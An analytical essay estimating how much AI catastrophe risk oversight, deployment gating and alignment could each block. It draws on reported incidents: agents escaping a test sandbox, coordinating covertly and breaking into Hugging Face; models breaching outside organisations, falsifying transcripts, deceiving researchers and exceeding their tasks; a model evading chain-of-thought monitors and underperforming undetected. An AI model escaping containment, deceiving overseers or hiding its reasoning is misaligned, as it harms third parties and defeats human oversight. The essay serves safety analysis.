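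They give the example of a system that has no direct connection to tools or networks but can still cause harm if people act on what it tells them. So access is necessary for every pathway only if it includes people reading the system's answers. Limiting tools or network connections would block some pathways, but nobody can block access in this wider sense while people are still using the system.

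Weak safeguards raise a bigger problem because Sienicki and Sienicki use a single variable for failures of evaluation, detection, containment, monitoring, intervention and governance. Different pathways could depend on different failures. A misuse pathway might require only that nobody screens customers, while a competitive one might require that no regulator can make rival companies wait. Both pathways would then include "weak safeguards", but no single safeguard could block both.

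Sienicki and Sienicki also keep a separate branch for gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems bit by bit until they can't take them back. They calculate total existential risk as the risk that passes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe plus the risk that doesn't. Both branches require recovery to fail, because the outcomes they study are permanent by definition. But rebuilding after a disaster is a very different task from regaining authority over automated institutions. And if a catastrophe kills billions of people, recovery can keep it from becoming permanent but can't bring those people back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore caution that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of one pathway, and that claims about overall risk require examining the other pathways.

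### Many small disruptions

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In the decisive type, a superintelligence suddenly causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative type, which may not require an extremely powerful AI, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

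In her example, set in 2040, five kinds of problem have been building up: manipulation, security threats, surveillance that erodes trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts crash the already unstable financial markets, people who no longer trust the media or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the AI applications involved would have been an existential threat alone.

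Kasirzadeh finds two features in both decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes. Economic, political and technical systems are so closely connected that damage spreads between them, and society loses its ability to correct itself. These features are candidates for shared components, but she argues that the two types need different governance. For the decisive type, she recommends centralised control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For the accumulative type, she recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. Neither arrangement could replace the other, even though both deal with society's failure to correct itself.

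The accumulative type is also a problem for solo shares because the disruptions may be interchangeable. Suppose society collapses if any three of Kasirzadeh's five problems become severe enough. There are ten ways to choose three problems out of five, so there are ten minimal pathways, and each problem belongs to six of them. If all five problems are severe, solving one still leaves four, so society collapses anyway and each problem has a solo share of zero. If exactly three are severe, solving any one of them prevents the collapse, so each of those three has a solo share of 100%. A component can therefore belong to most of the possible pathways and still be unnecessary in most of the catastrophes.

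This is an extreme form of the backup problem from the previous section. An intervention could get around it by acting on something the disruptions share. For example, power grids and payment systems that can run independently of each other might limit the damage whichever three problems combined. Nobody has measured how much this would help with AI risks, and Kasirzadeh says that how the feedback loops interact remains an open problem.

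The accumulative type also casts doubt on the five-pathway table's assumption that gating blocks gradual loss of control through the release of systems that do as asked. If no single release is dangerous, checks that assess one system at a time will approve them all. Gating would block this pathway only if the checks considered the combined effect of many releases. Otherwise, gating's solo share in the example would fall from 80% to 70%.

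### How a broad description increases a share

The oversight column in the same table has a similar weakness. Its 85% combines watching AI systems for harmful behaviour (pathways 1 and 2) with watching users for misuse (pathway 3). The share depends on how we describe the missing safeguard.

| Description of what is missing | Pathways | Solo share of supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone to stop a harmful action in time | 1, 2, 3 | 85% |
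| Anyone to stop harmful behaviour by AI systems | 1, 2 | 65% |
| Anyone to stop misuse by users | 3 | 20% |
| Anyone watching released systems and their users | 1, 3 | 70% |
| Anyone watching systems inside the developer | 2 | 15% |

All five descriptions are accurate, and the invented futures haven't changed. If watching AI systems and watching users are separate projects with separate staff and tools, neither would avert 85% of the risk by itself. But if a company runs one monitor that reads everything passing through its released systems, that monitor covers both what users ask for and what the system does. It could avert 70% of the risk if it worked perfectly. Reaching 85% would also require the company to watch its own internal systems.

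Dividing a component into parts doesn't always reduce the share of risk that blocking one part would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if two independent monitors both miss the same harmful action. Both failures are necessary, so making either monitor perfect would prevent as much as making both perfect. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins these two failures, and each keeps the full share. If either failure were enough by itself, an OR gate would join them and split the share between them. So when someone claims a large share for a broad component, it helps to ask which gate joins its parts.

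The previous section could attribute 100% of cancer to "environment" because it used the word broadly. Rothman and Greenland use "genetic" just as broadly. They argue that even being killed by lightning has genetic causes, since genes influence athletic ability, which influences who is outside during a storm. They admit that this may seem stretched.

But a component with a 100% share can also be specific enough to block. Rothman and Greenland also discuss yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. As with phenylketonuria, the trait requires both the genes and the diet, so a farmer can prevent it entirely by feeding all the birds white corn. "Environment" has a 100% share in cancer too, but it covers too many things to remove with a single change like this.

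The difference is that one specific action blocks the component in every pathway. In the models of AI catastrophe, "weak safeguards" fails this test because it covers at least six kinds of failure. The broad version of oversight from *AI Survival Stories* fails too, and alignment can as well. If we define alignment to include refusing to help malicious users, and assume that thieves can't remove the refusals, its share in the five-pathway example rises from 65% to 90%, which is more than oversight's share. That increase is justified only if the same work gives a system harmless goals and makes it refuse harmful requests.

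The existence of a capable enough AI system does better on this test than any other component, because never building such a system would block every pathway in these models. But the answer depends on what counts as capable enough. Cappelen and colleagues describe bans that range from allowing existing systems but stopping the development of more powerful ones, to ending machine learning, to outlawing artificial computation. A ban on superintelligence would block the pathways in Barrett and Baum's model, but it might do little about Kasirzadeh's accumulative type, where widely used assistants and automated trading help cause the collapse. A ban broad enough to cover both would have to include systems that people already use and that nobody considers dangerous on their own.

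## How much of the risk can oversight block?

A catastrophe requires harmful action, whether by a system with terrible goals or by a terrorist using an obedient one. If people always notice that action and stop it in time, neither can cause a catastrophe. The overseers don't have to know why the harm was coming or predict it before the system's release. This is the strongest case for oversight, and it explains the 85% solo share in the five-pathway example.

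Oversight also has repeated chances to stop a large attack, because the attack takes many steps and catching one may be enough. If an attack has five steps and a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each, independently of the others, the attack gets through only about 3% of the time. But misses tend to be correlated. For example, if nobody is monitoring the machines the attacker uses, all five steps go unseen.

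The 85% figure holds only if oversight never fails on the pathways it covers. Its effectiveness (the probability that it blocks its component when needed) depends on whether anyone is watching where the harm happens, whether they notice it, and whether somebody stops it in time. These probabilities multiply, so if each is 90%, given that the earlier steps succeeded, oversight works about 73% of the time. In the example, it would avert about 62% of the risk instead of 85%.

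### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But the agents found they could leave messages in Artifactory, the service they installed software from, and flaws in the same service gave them a way onto the internet.

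METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The harm was tiny compared with a catastrophe, but the records show in unusual detail when people noticed and what they did. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the Hugging Face entry comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

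| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool, then on-call staff | Scanning of the internal network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | Staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems, then security staff | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took Artifactory offline and blocked the known routes, then resumed testing on 7 July |
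| By 16 July | Hugging Face | The break-in of 11–13 July | Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A cybersecurity tool | Unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 20 July found evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI's alarm went off eight days after the break-in began, in response to the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Two days before the alarm, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

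OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing signs and failing to act on them. The most telling warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when responders found the message board and understood that agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network, but let the run continue. OpenAI did act on 5 July, but the leaders handling that incident didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Agents built a new one on 8 July.

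METR mostly studied 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of who noticed what inside the company comes from OpenAI itself. METR did find that activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, though it doesn't know why so many ended then. OpenAI's first alert after the break-in came a week later, and it was Hugging Face, the victim, that stopped the intrusion.

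Whether an eight-day delay is too long depends on how fast the harm happens. Eight days would be quick enough for a slow fraud. But the break-in took about three days, and an equally fast attack with irreversible results would have been over before the developer's alarm went off.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second AI system can read it and alert staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI was already doing this for many of its training runs and most of its internal coding use, but not for the tests that led to the break-in.

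According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents' reasoning was often explicit. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

The claim should still be discounted somewhat. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching the behaviour that had occurred, so testing them on the same incident probably overstates how well they work. Paging someone also doesn't by itself stop the behaviour, as the 27 June alert showed.

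OpenAI has tried to fix the second problem with a new rule. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping is now the default, which could have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe. The drawback is false alarms. METR says the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. With 50,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand would page people 50 times, with half an hour each time to decide whether to stop the work. After dozens of false alarms, staff may check new alerts less carefully.

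People can't do all this reading themselves. The METR investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, so overseers can't assume the records are accurate.

The value of these monitors depends on the reasoning staying readable. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Nine months later it released GPT-6 Astra, which it acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control the reasoning's content. The news site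 Forkast reports that the measured level of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Model card passages in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* describe the fall in monitorability as "substantial" and present across most output lengths.

Part of the concern is the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, and that some of its reasoning steps are therefore not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that earlier press coverage of the technique had caused undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited its use.

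OpenAI's main reassurance is that the worst results come from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions and drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation using over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

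Those points count in Astra's favour, but most of them are about alignment. Oversight has to work when alignment has failed, as it has in a model that is trying to avoid detection. The lower number of flags is also ambiguous. If the system that raised them relied on written reasoning, fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was harder to see.

OpenAI has meanwhile extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. The monitoring now covers more places but uses a method that reveals less in each, so its overall effectiveness could have risen or fallen. OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer of protection, which is a smaller role for monitoring than the 85% in the example suggests.

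A developer that wants to rely on oversight could set out its reasons in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for one context may not hold in another. In June 2026, a good safety case for OpenAI's public products could have cited safeguards that were switched off in the tests where the trouble began. A safety case for those tests would have needed its own evidence that someone was watching, would notice a problem, and had the authority to stop the run.

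### Small failures that add up

Cappelen and colleagues include oversight among their four layers of safety, but they doubt that it can protect humanity in the long run. They argue that most safety techniques depend on something fallible, which they call a bottleneck. A human supervisor can miss a warning, a shutdown switch can fail, and programmers can make mistakes in the monitoring code. Each bottleneck lets some risk through. Because they are asking whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, even a small recurring risk has time to accumulate.

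To see how much, suppose that oversight fails catastrophically with a probability of 0.1% a year, independently each year. Over 1,000 years, the probability of at least one failure is

> 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Keeping the total risk below 5% would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000. Cappelen and colleagues call this demand for near-perfect safety the perfection barrier.

The same oversight can avert a much larger share of the risk over a shorter period. Suppose it cuts the yearly risk by nine tenths, from 1% to 0.1%. Over 50 years, the total risk falls from about 39% to about 5%, so oversight averts 88% of it. Over 1,000 years, the total falls from almost 100% to 63%, so oversight averts only 37%. People who think oversight can block most of the risk and people who think it is hopeless may therefore agree about how well it works each year and disagree only about which period to consider.

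The risk also accumulates only if the failures are at least partly independent, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge. If oversight would either fail in its first year or never fail, a 0.1% risk in that year would be the whole risk. The truth is probably in between. Some of the uncertainty is about whether a method works at all, which only has to be resolved once, but the rest comes back with each new system, team and set of tools.

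A more important reply is that the yearly risk may fall. Cappelen and colleagues consider this themselves, since more capable AI could help people make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every decade. The yearly risks then add up to

> 10 × (0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% + …) = 2%

so the total stays just under 2%, however long humanity lasts. Almost all of it comes in the first few decades. On this view, oversight doesn't have to be nearly perfect at the start, as long as it keeps improving.

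But the improvement has to continue. If one bottleneck keeps the yearly risk from falling below 0.01%, perhaps because a tired person still has to make the final decision, the total risk over 1,000 years is about 11%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety will sometimes be ahead of danger and sometimes behind it, which they call equilibrium fluctuation. New capabilities will sometimes arrive before anyone has learned to control them. If that raised the yearly risk to 1% for five years in every century, the total would be about 41%, even with the risk halving every decade in between.

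The disagreement is about how often the bad periods come and how dangerous they are. The Hugging Face incident looks like a mild one. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox (the sealed-off computer environment for the agents), but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Within weeks, OpenAI had extended its monitoring and tightened its rules for responding to alerts. This fits both views, since safety measures fell behind and then began to catch up. We can't infer from one incident how often they will fall behind, or whether the next delay will be as harmless.

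Cappelen and colleagues also argue that successful oversight undermines itself. While systems stay safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and developers will be tempted to give up a little control for a lot of capability. If so, some of the safety gained from oversight will be lost as developers build systems that are harder to oversee. The solo share leaves this out because it holds everything else fixed. Developers do sometimes slow down after oversight fails. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. But this doesn't answer the worry about what happens when oversight works.

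Cappelen and colleagues say that any attempt to ensure that AI systems are aligned also faces bottlenecks and the need for near-perfection, so these problems don't make oversight worse than the alternatives. Their argument is a reason to distrust long-run promises about any safeguard that has to keep working.

In a published reply to their paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questions the assumption that one successful layer is enough. She draws on Kasirzadeh's accumulative type of catastrophe, a collapse that no single agent has to plan. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent it, and even a technical limit on how powerful AI can become might not.

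She compares this to banking. For decades before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the early shortages caused no failures that might have led to stricter rules. The system looked fine until it was too fragile to absorb a shock. Someone checking individual transactions for wrongdoing could have missed the problem.

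Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the resilience of the system as a whole, as central banks do with stress tests that estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. If such monitoring could detect the gradual loss of control in the five-pathway example early enough for people to reverse it, the share of the risk that oversight alone could block would rise from 85% to 95%. This monitoring would be separate from reading an agent's reasoning, and Vredenburgh says that much of the work of measuring societies' vulnerability to AI remains to be done.

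## How much of the risk can deployment gating block?

If a company never releases a dangerous system, the public cannot misuse it, and the system cannot act through millions of accounts and customers' networks. This holds whether the danger comes from the system's goals, its users, or widespread reliance on it. That is why gating has an 80% solo share in the five-pathway example, even though it doesn't make the system behave better.

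Gating also leaves more time to decide than oversight does. Overseers may have minutes to stop an attack, while a company deciding on a release can take weeks, and can wait longer if it is still unsure. Waiting costs money and delays any benefits from the system, but the company can still choose to release it later, whereas it often can't undo a release.

The 80% figure assumes that every developer has a deployment gate and blocks the release of any dangerous system. Even then, the figure leaves out harm a system can do before anyone decides whether to release it.

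### Harm that starts before release

In the example, 15 of the 100 catastrophes begin inside an AI developer, and gating blocks none of them. Nothing close to a catastrophe has happened this way, but smaller incidents have.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests of their hacking ability. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The earliest incidents date to April. Anthropic began looking for them only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had found all three by the next day. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had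 noticed anything.

The three models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to models for general use. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. So a developer can have good safeguards at release and still run its least protected systems in-house.

Anthropic runs these tests to find out what safeguards a release will need. A stricter gate means more tests of more dangerous abilities, which could add to the risk inside the developer unless the tests are at least as secure as the product. Anthropic similarly concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standards as any other system its models run in.

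OpenAI had a similar problem during training on 20 September 2026, when an agent got past its network restrictions and sent requests to an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic safety switch failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in the most severe cases, though this alert may not have counted as one. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, though that figure comes from a broader review and may include released models.

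The 15 futures may understate the problem, because a gate keeps a dangerous system inside its developer, where it can still do harm. In 50 of the example's futures, a system with harmful goals is released and nobody stops it. If gating had kept that system inside the company, it would still have had harmful goals and nobody to stop it. If it would then have caused a catastrophe from inside in 10 of those 50 futures, gating's solo share would fall from 80% to 70%. OpenAI says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

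Companies can partly deal with this by gating internal use too. When OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This counts as gating because it withholds wider access until the security around the system passes a check. But developers have to train and test a system before any check can establish how dangerous it is.

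### Developers without a gate

A gate only affects the developers who adopt it. If the developers responsible for 70% of the 80 catastrophes that gating could block adopt perfect gates, and the rest adopt none, gating averts 56 of the 100 catastrophes instead of 80.

The 70% is a share of possible futures, which could be quite different from the market share of the developers who adopt gates. If the companies that refuse to adopt gates are also the careless ones, signing up the makers of 70% of AI systems might cover far less than 70% of the risk.

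The figure of 56 also assumes that each catastrophe depends on a single developer. If several developers are on course to cause one, a single gate prevents much less of the risk. Suppose there are three developers, and each independently has a 50% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 87.5%. It falls to 75% if one developer adopts a perfect gate, to 50% if a second does too, and to zero if all three do. The first gate averts one seventh of the original risk, the second two sevenths, and the third four sevenths. If each developer's chance were 1% instead, each gate would avert about a third of the original risk.

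The backup problem also applies to developers, because if one holds back, another may still release something catastrophic. If most developers are likely to do so, one company's restraint would reduce the risk only a little, but a rule that binds all of them would reduce it a great deal.

### Preventing harm or only delaying it

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. No one can withdraw such a model afterwards. So when assessing a gate on a closed model, it helps to know how long an open model with the same abilities will take to appear.

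In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models had trailed the best models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the older model's. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers aim harder at the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

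The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at 6–7 months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These estimates matter most for misuse. A terrorist can switch to another developer's system, so if one company withholds a dangerous ability and an open model has it six months later, the gate delays the misuse by six months. A delay that short adds almost nothing to the solo share over fifty years. If catastrophes were spread evenly over the period, postponing each one by four months would avert about 0.7% of them (4 months out of 600), and a seven-month delay would avert about 1.2%.

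A deployment gate is more likely to prevent harm when the danger is specific to one system. Suppose training has given a model an unintended aim that would lead it to seize power. Another company's equally capable model might not have that aim, so withholding the first model could prevent the catastrophe for good. But if current training methods tend to produce such aims, the other company's model will probably have one too, and withholding the first would only delay the catastrophe.

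A delay can still prevent harm if people use the time. The best argument for giving trusted security researchers a powerful hacking model first is that they can find flaws and get them fixed before anyone else has a model good enough to exploit them. Six months may be plenty for a company that patches quickly. But the fixes have to reach users, and they can help attackers before then. In a report that Epoch AI lists for late October, GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

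The lag might also depend on the gate. If developers of open models learn from closed ones, for instance by training on their outputs, withholding a closed model slows them too. If they don't, an open model could catch up with a closed one that is withheld for longer than the lag.

### Whether companies hold dangerous systems back

A company will sometimes cancel a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met safety standards. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had ignored instructions in internal testing, acted beyond its assigned tasks, and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying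 it wanted the model to be better at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what it had done.

OpenAI scrapped the release during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls a heated battle with Anthropic, which is evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always force a release. But the decision did OpenAI limited harm, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. A company that accepts a delay of seven or eight weeks might not accept one of several years.

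It probably also helped that customers would mind the fault, since few would buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Gating is harder when a system that endangers other people works very well for its customers.

GPT-6 Astra was closer to that case. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that this rating means the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, then released the model in September, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers. It kept the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber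 tools* (2026).

So the "Critical" rating led to conditions on the release but did not prevent it. That may have been reasonable, but it is weaker gating than in the example, where the public never gets the dangerous system. Here the public gets the system, and OpenAI relies on refusals, automatic filters and later detection to keep people from using its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI retests Astra against the ways around its refusals that earlier testing found, and uses automated attacks to look for others, but a new method that nobody at OpenAI has thought of could still work. Much of this protection is oversight, so if monitoring fails, this kind of gate partly fails too.

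Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy to make pausing depend on its lead over competitors. It no longer promises to pause when a rival is close behind.

There is a serious argument for stopping only with a big lead. If three developers are equally dangerous, the first one to stop averts only a seventh of the risk and may give the lead to a less careful developer. But if all three adopt this condition, nobody stops in a close race because nobody has a big lead. The risk then stays at 87.5%, even though all three could have brought it to zero by stopping together. The condition also fails at a bad time, since developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race.

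A rule from outside could get around this, because no developer would have to stop alone. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider if it refuses. These powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

But the Act doesn't require a company to get the Commission's permission before it releases a general-purpose model, though the Commission can intervene afterwards. Intervening after release could work well for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, since the developer can switch it off. A recall does little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

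### Tests that have to find the danger

Even a company that would always withhold a dangerous system can do so only if it knows the system is dangerous. Its tests can miss an ability because nobody thought to look for it, or because the testers stopped before finding the right way to bring it out. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, which matters most when judging a system's goals.

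Companies can allow for poor tests by delaying a release when the results are inconclusive. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, though it didn't claim to have shown them. A company that waits for proof of danger would release a system with such results. Delaying on inconclusive results causes more false alarms, and as models improve and "cannot rule out" applies to nearly all of them, a company under commercial pressure may start to reinterpret the phrase.

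The success rates for coverage, testing and resolve multiply, as they do for the steps of oversight. Suppose gates cover 70% of the 80 affected futures, tests detect the danger in 80% of those, and the company then holds the system back 80% of the time. Gating would avert 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 80, or about 36 of the 100 catastrophes.

Small failures add up for gates as they do for oversight, but for gates the risk recurs with each new model. Between early September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI decided whether to release at least five models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about two dozen a year. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of letting a dangerous system through, the chance of at least one mistake in a year would be about 21%.

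## How much of the risk can alignment block?

A system with no harmful goals does not need guarding, and its developer does not need to withhold it because of its goals. Alignment also helps where the other two interventions may not, such as on a machine that nobody monitors, or inside a developer before anyone has decided on a release. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic investigated how its own models had broken into outside organisations, and concluded that a model should behave well even when every other defence fails.

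In the five-pathway example, alignment alone would prevent only 65 of the 100 catastrophes, because it does nothing about misuse (25) or gradual loss of control (10).

### Does an aligned system refuse bad requests?

The 65% figure depends on a narrow meaning of alignment, which covers only the system's own goals. Cappelen and colleagues use the word this way, and Carlsmith uses it in roughly the same way when he asks how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 is similarly narrow, covering harmful actions the model itself takes but not harm that humans intend.

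Other researchers use a wider meaning of "alignment" that includes refusing malicious users. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) counts complying with a disguised harmful request (a "jailbreak") as an alignment failure. Anthropic also uses the wider meaning, and includes resistance to misuse in the alignment assessment in its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026).

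As with any broad description, the wider meaning has a larger share.

| What "aligned" means | Pathways blocked | Solo share |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no harmful goals of its own | 1, 2 | 65% |
| It also refuses malicious users, but thieves can remove the refusals | 1, 2, 3 | 85% |
| It also refuses malicious users, and thieves can't remove the refusals | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 90% |

Expecting alignment to block 85% of the risk is more realistic than expecting 90%, because thieves who steal a model's weights can retrain it. Chen and colleagues used about half an hour of training on a single chip to change how small models respond to harmful requests. They were making the models safer, but someone could presumably train a model to be less safe.

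Even the 85% assumes that the refusals come from the model itself. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), separate classifiers block risky requests to Fable, and a less capable model answers instead. Approved organisations can get the less restricted version. Under the definitions in the first section, the classifiers are a form of oversight and the approval process is a form of gating. Crediting their effect to alignment only moves risk reduction from one column of the table to another.

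A model can also do well on one meaning of alignment and badly on the other. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the usual extra safeguards.

Neither meaning covers gradual loss of control, because nobody in that pathway makes a request that a system should refuse. An even wider meaning might cover it, for example if systems returned decisions to people who had stopped paying attention. But customers would be paying for systems that reduce their workload.

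### Training models not to misbehave in secret

The best-known attempt to train away this kind of behaviour is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught OpenAI's models to read and reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Then they ran 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training, with more than 180 test environments in all.

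The training cut covert actions roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. It also helped, but less, when the researchers had first given a model a hidden misaligned goal.

Developers run so many copies of a model that a 0.4% rate could still matter. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 0.4% chance of acting covertly, the chance that at least one would is about 98%. But one agent secretly breaking a rule is much less serious than a catastrophe. The chances also may not be independent, since the copies share dispositions. If 0.4% means that every copy misbehaves in 4 out of every 1,000 kinds of situation, the danger depends on whether one of those situations gives the copies an opportunity to do serious harm.

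It is also unclear how much of the drop would carry over to real use. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. The researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that it explains part of the drop.

How much awareness distorts a result depends on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises one, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

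> real rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − share of tests that the model recognises)

If the model recognises 43% of tests, a measured rate of 0.4% implies a real rate of about 0.7%. If it recognises 99%, the real rate is 40%.

The 43% figure is real, but it comes from a newer model and measures something slightly different. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript. In 43% of them, the evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

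Help Net Security reports the results of another test, in which Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks required a model to escape.

| Model, in order of release | Tasks where it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts where awareness of a test affected a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
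| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

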